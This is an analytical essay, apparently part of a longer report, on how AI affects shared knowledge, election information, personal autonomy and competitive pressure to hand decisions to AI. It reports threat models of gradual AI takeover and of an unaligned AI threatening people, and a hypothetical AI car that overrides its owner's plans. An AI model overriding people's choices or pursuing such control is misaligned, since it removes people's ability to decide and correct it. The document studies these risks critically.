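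Labels have much less effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most people believed the labels. Warnings about bias have more effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people who saw an AI as politically biased thought it less persuasive, but also trusted AI less as a source of reliable information. People who discount everything an AI tells them are harder to mislead, but it is also harder to correct their mistakes.

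Most remedies for the personal conversations where the risk is greatest are so far only proposals. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on how users fare in the long run instead of on immediate approval, and having assistants check in with users from time to time, as friends do. They have tested neither idea, and learning how a decision turned out months later takes far more effort than counting thumbs-up clicks.

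## Whether shared knowledge gets better or worse

Someone who questions everything an AI assistant tells them still has to check it against something, usually a record other people made. In this sense knowledge belongs to a society, in which some people find things out, others check them, and teachers, journalists and websites pass them on. AI now plays a part in each of these steps, so it can improve or spoil the knowledge that even careful people rely on.

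In its 2026 essay *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that public knowledge could well become much better or much worse than it has ever been. A more specific worry, from an economic model of the same year, is that accurate advice may leave people with too little reason to learn.

### What AI adds at each stage

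AI can research questions that would take too many people too long, and it can spread findings beyond the specialist communities where they tend to stay. But faster research also speeds up changes in the world that people are trying to understand. Forethought thinks technology could change so quickly that even the best tools would not let people keep up. A society could then learn more every year and still understand a smaller share of what was happening.

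Software could also make claims easier to check, by tracing them back to their source or showing how often a politician's past statements turned out to be true. But in fields where answers are hard to verify, AI can produce plausible errors faster than anyone can find them. It can also fabricate the recordings and documents that people would use as evidence. Even when nobody believes them, good fakes give people a reason to dismiss genuine recordings.

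AI can explain specialist knowledge to people who could never have followed the original sources. It can also hold someone's attention so well that they seldom hear from anyone else. Forethought describes closed bubbles in which AI systems filter nearly everything a person reads, leaving that person less contact with outside views than today's social media feeds do.

All this could happen without bad intentions, but people with bad intentions would also gain new opportunities. A government could bury an awkward report under hundreds of readable ones, or monitor conversations so closely that people become afraid to think aloud. If most people get their information through a few AI systems, whoever controls one of them can influence millions at once. Forethought adds that a company might bias its AI unintentionally, by training it to increase profits.

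### Why an early change could grow

Forethought expects any improvement or decline in shared knowledge to reinforce itself, because people with good information and good tools can recognise good tools more easily than people with bad ones. The essay gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement, and cults that cut members off from doubting relatives as an example of decline. AI adds another feedback loop, because what today's models write becomes training data for later ones. Early systems also shape what users expect, and so what companies can sell.

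Other forces help protect shared knowledge. Distorting it has always taken many willing helpers, and the more a regime lies, the more opposition it tends to provoke. People who notice that they can't trust a source find new ways of checking. Reality also limits how wrong beliefs can get. Forethought thinks AI could weaken these protections, since software can replace the helpers, and people may adapt too slowly. It considers the outcome undecided because the same feedback loops can improve or degrade shared knowledge, so a lot depends on which tools people build and adopt first.

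A self-reinforcing loop can level off. If each false claim in one generation of models produces an average of 0.5 new ones in the next, the total levels off at twice the original number, but if each produces 1.1, the total grows without limit. Forethought doesn't estimate how strong its loops are, so its argument shows that extreme outcomes are possible but not that they are likely.

The design of AI systems affects the strength of the training loop. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting its training data improve what people learn across a broad range of conditions, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. Specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data help in all the conditions studied, and replacing them with a single global system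 makes learning worse in at least one respect. The current market, with a handful of general-purpose models, looks more like the single global system.

### When accurate advice shrinks common knowledge

Those results concern how AI pools what people already believe, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether people will keep learning things worth pooling. A good decision usually requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to know about shares and bonds, but also how soon they will need the money.

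People often acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets their own system working again, and if they post the solution online, many strangers benefit. The programmer gains little from that wider benefit, so it is only a small part of their motivation. In the economic model it is no part of their motivation, and common knowledge is purely a by-product of people solving their own problems. If an AI solves those problems for them, they no longer have a reason to make the effort that produced common knowledge.

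The model measures the stock of common knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in what the community believes. The next generation's stock, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + Σ².

L is what the present generation's learning adds to the stock of shared knowledge, and Σ² (sigma squared) is how much the world changes in the meantime. If Σ² is 0.25 and nobody learns anything, a stock of 2 falls to 1.33. To keep the stock at 2, the generation has to add L = 2.

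People put effort e into learning until a little more would cost them as much as they gain from it:

e^(1/ε) = c × G(X) × g(Y).

G(X) is the chance that common knowledge is close enough to the truth to be useful. Y is how precisely a person knows their own circumstances, counting what the AI tells them, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve their chance of getting those circumstances right. The constant c covers the remaining details. ε sets how strongly effort responds to the reward for learning. At ε = 4, a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about 34%.

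In the model, if AI advice raises someone's chance of judging their own circumstances correctly from 68% to 95%, g(Y) falls to about a ninth of its previous value. That person makes better decisions today but has much less reason to learn anything that would also help others.

ε determines whether common knowledge can disappear completely. When the stock of common knowledge, X, is already small, halving it reduces the reward for learning by about 29%. It also reduces the learning needed to maintain the stock to about a quarter. At ε = 4, effort falls to a quarter as well, so the two changes balance. At ε = 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain even the smaller stock, so the stock keeps shrinking.

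If ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of common knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If ε is above 4, the stock can settle at either a high level or zero, with a tipping point in between, much as in the models of individual skill. More accurate AI raises that tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level disappears, and every society in the model ends up with no common knowledge, however much it started with.

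In this model, the best advice is therefore accurate but imperfect, because too much accuracy harms later generations more than it helps the present one. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that in very large communities the best accuracy is 1/α of the level that causes collapse, where α = 1 + 1/ε. Since collapse requires α below 1.25, the best accuracy is more than 80% of that level. A regulator aiming for it would have little room for error, particularly as nobody has measured ε.

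Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes the resulting policy. Regulators would first suspend AI systems that give personal advice until common knowledge recovered, then permanently limit their accuracy. Patients seem unlikely to accept medical advice that a regulator had deliberately made worse. The model also supports the gentler remedy of pooling what people learn more widely, through public forums and open archives. This always helps, but in large communities each doubling of the number of people who share knowledge raises the AI accuracy they can tolerate by only the same fixed amount.

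### How much depends on the assumptions

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the economic model, one of which is that ε has not been measured. A value above 4 would mean that people give up learning very readily. Doctors and engineers can't do that, because they have to train for years whatever the reward for an extra hour of study. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such professional standards make collapse less likely. Amateur investors and people who look up their own symptoms don't have to meet any such standards.

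The critique also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is false for mathematics in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which AI adds a steady flow of new general knowledge. The stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, but people still learn less as AI advice improves, so the stock is smaller than it would be if they kept learning as much. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add real knowledge mainly where something can check its output mechanically, as Lean does for proofs. Elsewhere, models that train on their own unchecked text may just repeat their errors.

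The model also assumes that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, which seems too strong. An AI that recommends an investment can account for how markets work, and a user who knows nothing about bonds may still do well by following its advice. If the AI also keeps up with changes in the world, people's decisions could stay good even as their own knowledge shrank.

There is some evidence for the first step, in which people stop contributing. The critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines do not show that shared knowledge is shrinking, since repeated questions about the same error add nothing to it. It would be more worrying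 if people had stopped posting solutions to new problems, because nobody else can find a solution reached in a private chat unless it is published.

### What chatbots told voters

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested how well AI passes on established facts. A state's voter registration deadline is public and has one right answer, but deadlines vary by state and can change between elections.

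In October the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the mistake could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its programming interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and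 got similar answers.

Claude is one of the most capable systems available, so its poor result is evidence that capability alone will not make AI a reliable source. An assistant that can prove theorems may still give last year's deadline if it does not look up the current one.

Other tests gave very different figures. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that factual errors fell from 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in late 2025 to none in early 2026, although many answers left out things a voter needed to know. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that a Princeton researcher found chatbots about 92 to 95% accurate on who could vote and on when, where and how to vote. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.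 *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, leading chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

The results differ partly because the tests counted different things. An answer can be true but incomplete, and a long guide has more room for error than a single date. The tests also covered different products and questions, so they can't show whether AI got worse between the spring and the autumn. None of them compared chatbots with the sources voters would otherwise have turned to, such as search engines or neighbours.

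Few people were exposed to these errors. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of American adults used chatbots for this purpose. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% had received a potentially misleading answer, about 0.5% of adults would have received one, and some of them would have checked elsewhere. People asking in Spanish would have been worse served, though. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

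Campaigns have also begun writing material for chatbots to repeat, according to Bot Mutiny. Gardner's figures suggest this might work on questions about opponents' attacks on a candidate. When researchers asked such questions, reference works such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the sources cited to 4%, while partisan outlets, social media and local news gained. Partisan outlets still made up only 8.3% of the sources.

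### Propaganda and music that few people wanted

It is now easier to produce persuasive material than to reach people with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two influence campaigns whose accounts the company had closed in October 2026. The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used AI to write social media comments in bulk, but the comments drew little attention.

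The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' original research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT for other things, including fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. In these campaigns, a plausible institution and a few forgeries had more effect than a large volume of text.

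Forethought worries that AI will replace the willing helpers that propaganda has always needed. The Russian campaign still needed human helpers, though it deceived them instead of finding willing ones. But OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, which may be the clumsy ones. It also has an interest in showing that misuse of its product does little damage.

Music has a similar gap between supply and audience. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that share still held, real listening to these tracks would be below half a percent of all streams.

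Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the low figures may reflect its filtering as much as listeners' taste. Either way, the large volume of AI tracks did not take over what people heard. The comparison with knowledge is limited, because a listener can tell at once whether they like a song, while a voter who reads the wrong deadline may find out only after it has passed.

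### Tools that help people check

Forethought would like AI to strengthen filters of this kind. It imagines notes on any web page that flag what other readers found misleading, software that highlights loaded language, a full history of where a claim came from, and forecasts as good as the best human forecasters' for anyone who wants them. Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that model quality is much less of an obstacle than it was two years ago. Many of these tools could probably work with existing models if people put serious effort into building them.

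People already use ordinary chatbots to check facts. This was among the most common purposes in the Pew Research Center's survey of 5,273 American adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots by posing as people who sympathised with false theories about American elections, such as rigged voting machines, and pressing further when a chatbot disagreed. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center tells Hendrix (2026) that every chatbot disputed every theory, though he had expected them to eventually agree. But the theories were old, and models could learn from many published rebuttals, so a new rumour on election night would be harder to rebut.

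The chatbots did worse at tracing sources. Half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Some of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. How well a tool can trace claims depends on the records it can reach. Norden does not know what chatbots will do if agencies they have learned to rely on start publishing false information.

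The chatbots were worst at recognising fakes. The researchers used AI tools to make pictures and documents that seemed to prove election fraud, and every tool produced some deceptive images. ChatGPT at first refused to forge a federal document, then offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster version of ChatGPT changed the name to the real department on request. When the researchers showed chatbots the fakes, the chatbots often called them genuine, even images they had made themselves, and sometimes credited the images to real photographers.

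Marking AI images when they are made would be more reliable than guessing afterwards which images are AI-made. A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies to embed such a mark, but it doesn't require the mark to be readable by other companies' tools. A common standard would solve this for the companies that comply. Anyone could still make unmarked fakes with software outside the law's reach, so marking genuine recordings when they are made may prove more useful.

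American elections also have paper records, a safeguard that does not depend on detecting fakes. Ten or fifteen years ago, many voting systems kept no such record. Now almost every state has one for every vote, with Louisiana an exception, and officials check the machines' counts against the paper. A forged video of a rigged machine cannot change what is on the ballots, although people still have to trust those who count them. Few other public questions can be checked against a record like this, and creating one takes money and years of work before anyone needs it.

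## Whether people still choose when AI decides better

Accurate information doesn't settle who should decide. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose their freedom even if no rival forced their choices and the AI served their interests. Krook imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of human tasks on its own, that makes far better decisions than people do. People could ignore it and have worse lives, or obey it and no longer run their lives at all.

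### Krook's dilemma

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People are autonomous, meaning that they can set the course of their own lives without outside control, and nothing could compensate them for losing this.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it is illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
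4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will favour them and resist human decision-making.

If nothing can compensate people for losing their autonomy, deciding for oneself is never illogical, even when the result is worse. People who do so give up some money or comfort to keep their autonomy, which Krook considers more valuable than either. Deferring to AI looks like the only rational option because comparing results leaves out the value of choosing.

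Krook could still predict that people will give up their autonomy because they are tired or overwhelmed, even if they would be better off keeping it. There is some evidence for this. The head of the dating company Bumble has explored having users' chatbots date each other to find good matches. But Krook also cites a survey in which people were willing to take an AI's legal advice on tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not on divorce. They seem to have been more careful with more personal decisions, though habits may change as AI improves.

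There is now strong evidence that AI will outdo people at many tasks. Krook cites GPT-4's score of 90% on the American medical licensing exam, among other evidence, and today's systems are much stronger. But no exam tests how well a system decides what someone should do with their life, and scoring one would require people to agree first on what a good life is.

Krook compares people who are comfortable under an AGI's direction to the "happy slaves" that defenders of American slavery described. The comparison is a fair warning that contentment does not prove freedom, but enslaved people could not leave. Krook defines a free person as someone not subject to another's arbitrary power. By that definition, people stay free if they can ignore the AI's advice, however good it is, and are unfree if they cannot stop an AI that controls them, even one that treats them well.

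### Reaching a goal and setting it

Krook's main example is the self-driving car. According to insurance data, Waymo's cars have 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Some writers already ask whether people have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous.

The insurance data support letting the car drive, but not letting it cancel the party, because accident records don't measure how much risk a friendship is worth. The car is better at reaching the goal, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the goal. Driving is a slightly awkward example because bad drivers endanger other people, so a society might reasonably ban human driving to protect them. It would have no such reason to take away people's choice of partner or career, which Krook also expects AI to make for them.

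Krook says the dilemma is not an alignment problem, because the AGI would act in humanity's best interests. But acting in people's interests is different from doing what they want. If most people want to choose their own careers, an AI that chooses for them is poorly aligned with them, even if they end up richer. This objection applies unless people have asked the AI to take over.

A harder case is an AI that can predict what someone would want after careful thought. It might choose the job they would have chosen and save them months of worry. But a person deciding between two careers may not yet have a settled preference to predict. Making the decision is partly how they work out what they care about, and it gives them a reason to stand by their choice.

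Other choices have value because a particular person makes them. An apology that an AI decided to send means less to the person who receives it, even if the wording is perfect. People also like to do some things for their own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and who should have authority over the important decisions. Trust, money and the value they placed on taking part influenced those judgments. So a person may reasonably choose a holiday destination and let an AI book the whole trip, or do the planning themselves because they enjoy it.

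### Surgeons, managers and guardians

People already defer to others who decide better than they do, on very different terms:

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who can check | Who can take the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and surgeon | The patient | Other doctors | The patient, until the operation begins |
| Client and investment manager | The client | The client, auditors and other managers | The client, who bears any losses so far |
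| Young heir and estate manager | In practice, the manager | Nobody the heir has reason to trust | The heir, but only on paper |
| Person under a conservatorship | The conservator | The court | The court |
| Person who signs away the right to reconsider | The person, once | Anyone, but to no effect | Nobody |

A surgical patient cannot perform the operation or understand most of it, but still decides whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. This deference is limited, and it is informed if the surgeon has explained the risk honestly. An unconscious patient needs someone else to decide. According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future medical care, human proxies are supposed to follow the patient's wishes under policy, but they often reinterpret or override them under stress. An AI that knew the patient's wishes might follow them more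 faithfully than a frightened relative would, so letting it decide could give the patient more say.

The investment client has a harder time checking, because a rising market makes a poor manager look good. But the client can compare results over several years and move the money. In Ajeya Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company has the same legal right to dismiss a manager but cannot tell when to use it. AI Impacts quotes Cotra as saying that the child needs someone only until he grows up and can take over the company himself. People will not grow up to match AI. In some fields they have better checks than the child does, such as mathematics, where a simple program can verify a proof that no person could have found. Where no such check exists, they are in much the same position as the child.

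A calculation with invented numbers shows the value of being able to leave. Suppose an AI adviser has a 95% chance of making someone's life better by 1 unit a year and a 5% chance of making it worse by 10. If the person commits to it for 40 years, the expected gain is 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 400 = 18 units. If they can leave, and would notice a bad adviser after two years, the expected gain is 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 20 = 37. If the chance of a bad adviser is 10%, the permanent commitment has an expected loss of 4 units, while the arrangement they can leave still has an expected gain of 34. Being able to leave is an advantage whenever the adviser might be bad and the person would notice.

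Krook compares life under an AGI to conservatorship, in which a judge finds someone unable to manage their affairs and appoints a guardian to decide in their interests. The singer Britney Spears was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Krook reports that it gave her father control over her money, work, daily schedule and whether she could marry, although she went on world tours during it. In June 2021 she told the court, "I just want my life back." Krook thinks an AGI would put all of humanity in this position, and that its better decisions would justify this.

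But courts do not appoint guardians merely because someone else would decide better. People whose financial advisers make better decisions than they do still keep legal control of their savings. Krook notes that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort, for people who cannot protect their own interests, and an adult does not lose that ability when a more capable adviser becomes available. The comparison does give good reason to worry about how hard it would be to end an AI's control. Spears's conservatorship lasted 13 years even though she could appeal to a judge who was independent of her guardian. If an AGI had charge of everyone, including the judges, there would be no independent person to appeal to.

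Someone who gives up the right to reconsider has made a choice, but can't make another on that subject. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom used to justify it. Smaller binding commitments can be sensible. Many people lock up savings until retirement because they don't trust themselves to leave the money alone. They know what they are giving up and when they will get it back, whereas people who gave AI open-ended authority would not.

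Few people would sign such a transfer. More likely, they would keep the right to take decisions back but lose the practical ability to do so, because their skills had faded or because rivals who deferred more to AI would overtake them.

### The case for handing over

Some philosophers question whether people should always keep control over AI. Chin and colleagues summarise a 2022 paper in which Nyholm argues that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may be wrong too. Krook also appeals to slavery, but worries about people being controlled, while Nyholm worries about people controlling AI. Nyholm's worry is strongest if AI systems have interests of their own, which nobody has established. In a 2023 reply, Vacek suggests that people should have limited yet considerable control over AI.

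Chin and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by separating control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. People could have the second kind of control without the first, just as a patient can refuse an operation without running the hospital. AI systems could then have a good deal of independence, as long as people could still set goals and reach them.

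Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts for a different reason that human control is always better. He argues that AI might live up to human moral standards better than people do, partly because companies train it to be honest and unselfish, so a takeover by a human using AI could be worse than a takeover by AI itself. This is a serious objection to assuming that any human in charge is better than none, but it compares AI with someone who seizes power, and most people would prefer neither. People also cannot justify handing over control because of an AI's good motives until they can reliably check those motives. If they were wrong, a permanent transfer would also bind later generations, who had no part in the decision.

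### What OpenAI and Microsoft have written down

AI companies have begun to address these questions in documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

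OpenAI's Model Spec covers cases where an AI can predict what someone would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its example of a user who might later regret an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of what the user might decide as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. The model must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

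OpenAI also rejects the role that Krook gives the AGI. Its *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. It still settles some of them, because it sets the outer limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users choose within whatever is left.

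Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published for consultation in September 2026, puts more weight on control. The 37-page document should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It predicts that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade (MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It also requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

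Krook treats the conflict between human control and better results as hopeless, but Microsoft's ranking settles it by putting control first, even though the result will sometimes be worse. This rule mainly protects people from a model that resists them. A user could still accept every suggestion and never tell the model to stop, even if it would obey.

Rules can reduce that kind of deference by having models return decisions to the user, and researchers can test whether models do so. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* suggests that users set the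 limits themselves, for instance by letting an agent do the work but requiring it to get their approval at certain points.

However, a person who approves a plan without understanding the alternatives may be deciding very little, and no rule about a model's behaviour can make its user want to think. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they had the final say.

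The documents also describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little help with difficult cases. The companies can also change the rules. The October revision let users override the principle that models should control the side effects of their actions. Previously, only OpenAI could change it.

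The rules also don't cover every model that people might use. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's code applies to the models it builds, but not to other companies' models that it hosts for customers. Someone who gets tired of an assistant that keeps handing decisions back can switch to one that makes the decisions for them.

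## How competition pushes people to hand over decisions

Someone who values making their own choices can put up with an assistant that keeps handing decisions back, but a firm that uses one may be too slow to compete with rivals that let AI decide immediately. Competition could therefore make people give up control even if nobody wanted to.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition might lead people to hand over decisions to AI. In this scenario, AI systems start by writing emails, then run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each step saves time or money, and faster operations need more AI to keep up. Eventually, switching the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods, as switching off the power grid would today. Governments can't give up AI either, because an army without it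 would lose to one that had it.

They describe this process confidently but do not estimate how much anyone loses by keeping people in charge. The argument depends heavily on the size of that loss and on whether it happens once or continues.

### Two teams

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated a very simple model of this competition. Two teams, A and B, each start with people in charge of a capable AI. Each team tells its AI what to aim for over the next week, and the team with more power at the end survives. Team A asks for as much power as possible, while Team B asks for as much as it can get while ensuring that its people stay in charge. Those who think competition will push people out of power predict that Team A survives but its people lose power, because they never asked their AI to keep them in charge.

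Mathematically, adding a condition can never improve the best result an AI can achieve, so if the two AIs are equally good, B can at best tie with A. They tie if the strategy that brings most power also leaves people in charge, or would do so after a minor adjustment. The model's result depends on the assumption that the condition weakens B. Because only one team survives in the model, even a tiny disadvantage means total defeat, whereas in most markets a slightly weaker firm just has a slightly smaller share.

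Sceptics of the argument reply that if B's AI is aligned with B's people, it can pursue power in the same way as A's, building the same factories and running the same number of AI systems. The only extra requirements are to keep B's people alive and let them decide in the long run what to do with the proceeds, which should take few resources once AI is highly capable. The sceptics would also have B's people ask the AI to make them as powerful as it can on average, instead of asking it to guarantee that they stay in charge. Such a guarantee may require large sacrifices, whereas the new instruction lets the AI take sensible risks.

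The two sides mean different things by "being in charge". The sceptics are happy for people to leave every decision to AI as long as people ultimately spend the profits. Their opponents expect people to lose control of the decisions. They argue that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for its human directors to deliberate will not survive. Both could be right, in which case a few people would own the results of a process they no longer followed.

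The pressure to replace people also depends on how many a firm still employs. Suppose an employee costs $5,000 a month and an AI system that does the same work costs $1,000. For $10,000 a month, one firm employs a person and five AI systems, while its rival runs ten AI systems. The rival gets the work of ten instead of six, and the person would have to do the work of five AI systems for the first firm to match it. But if one person oversees 500 AI systems, that person's pay is only about 1% of the firm's costs. Saving on wages is therefore a strong reason to replace ordinary workers but a weak reason to remove the last person in charge. Avoiding delay is a stronger reason to remove that person, because all 500 systems may be waiting for their answer.

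### One delay, or a handicap every week

Keeping people in charge is a greater competitive disadvantage if nobody yet knows how to align the AI. For this case, the sceptics imagine two AI companies in a race that only one can win. The careless company does not mind if its AI systems take over. The careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If staying in control were no disadvantage, the careful company would win half the time.

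Now suppose it stops for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two months of the six-month range. The chance that its people win and keep control is therefore

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The delay cuts the company's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk that alignment fails cuts its chance of winning with an aligned AI to 1/6. Stopping may still be the better choice despite these poor odds. Without a break, the company would win half the time, so carrying on would be better for its people only if their AI had more than a 1/3 chance of being aligned anyway.

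The sceptics think a company faces this disadvantage only once. If alignment succeeds, the company has an AI that helps keep its successors aligned, and the company can then compete on equal terms. The sceptics accept that the race could go badly, but they would blame careless rivals and misaligned AI rather than a gradual loss of human influence.

Their opponents expect the burden to recur with each new AI. Even an obedient AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners who are afraid of losing might agree. If they accept seven such offers, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Careful testing would improve those odds, but it may remain expensive even when the system turns out to be trustworthy, and a rival can always skip it.

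A hypothetical example shows how much this disagreement matters. Two rivals start with equal power and reinvest everything they gain, but one is at a disadvantage because it keeps people in charge.

| Cost of keeping people in charge | Power compared with the rival after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% every week | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1% every week, halving each year | 59% | 35% |

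The weekly figures come from raising 0.99 to the power of 52 for one year and 520 for ten. By the eleventh week, the small handicap adds up to more than the single large loss. If people get better at oversight and the handicap shrinks fast enough, the loss levels off.

A lasting cost compounds like this only if the rival uses its savings to grow faster. Suppose one firm spends 5% of its income on human oversight every year, while its rival pays the same percentage to shareholders. The first firm is less profitable, but it doesn't shrink. Firms already accept lower profits to pay for auditors and safety inspections.

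Understanding the AI's work looks like a lasting competitive disadvantage, and possibly a growing one. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the AI about its code took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they would need that extra time again on every new task. If faster AI cut the delegated work to one minute and understanding it still took another four and a half, careful programmers would take more than five times as long as careless ones. People can own the profits without this delay, so the sceptics' case is much stronger for ownership than for understanding or a real part in decisions.

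### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano gives a more general version of the sceptics' reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Suppose people, with the help of aligned AI, control 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. Whatever the unaligned AI does with its resources, people could do with an equal amount of their own. Each 1% should then do equally well on average, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. They might get more, since they could cooperate to shut the unaligned AI down.

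People do not yet know what they will want, so they need flexible influence, meaning resources they can put to any use later, while an AI with a fixed goal can commit itself at once. The assumption is that for every strategy open to the unaligned AI, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gives them about as much flexible influence.

Christiano proposed assuming this for the sake of argument, and discussed ten ways it could fail even if people solved alignment. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people. People cannot copy that strategy very well, because they need other people to survive and the AI may not.

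People may also care less about the distant future than the AI does, and spend resources that it would save. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage. Wei Dai objected in the comments on the post that even a one-time advantage could mean people lose much of the future's potential value, particularly if they would later wish they had cared more about it. Christiano shared the worry that people might not understand or care about the long term, and was especially concerned that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

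Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its users' wishes must also respect their ordinary mistakes, including failing to understand a subtle strategy a rival is using against them. An unaligned AI has no users to hold it back. Dai concluded that there is a basic tension between deferring to people and competing successfully.

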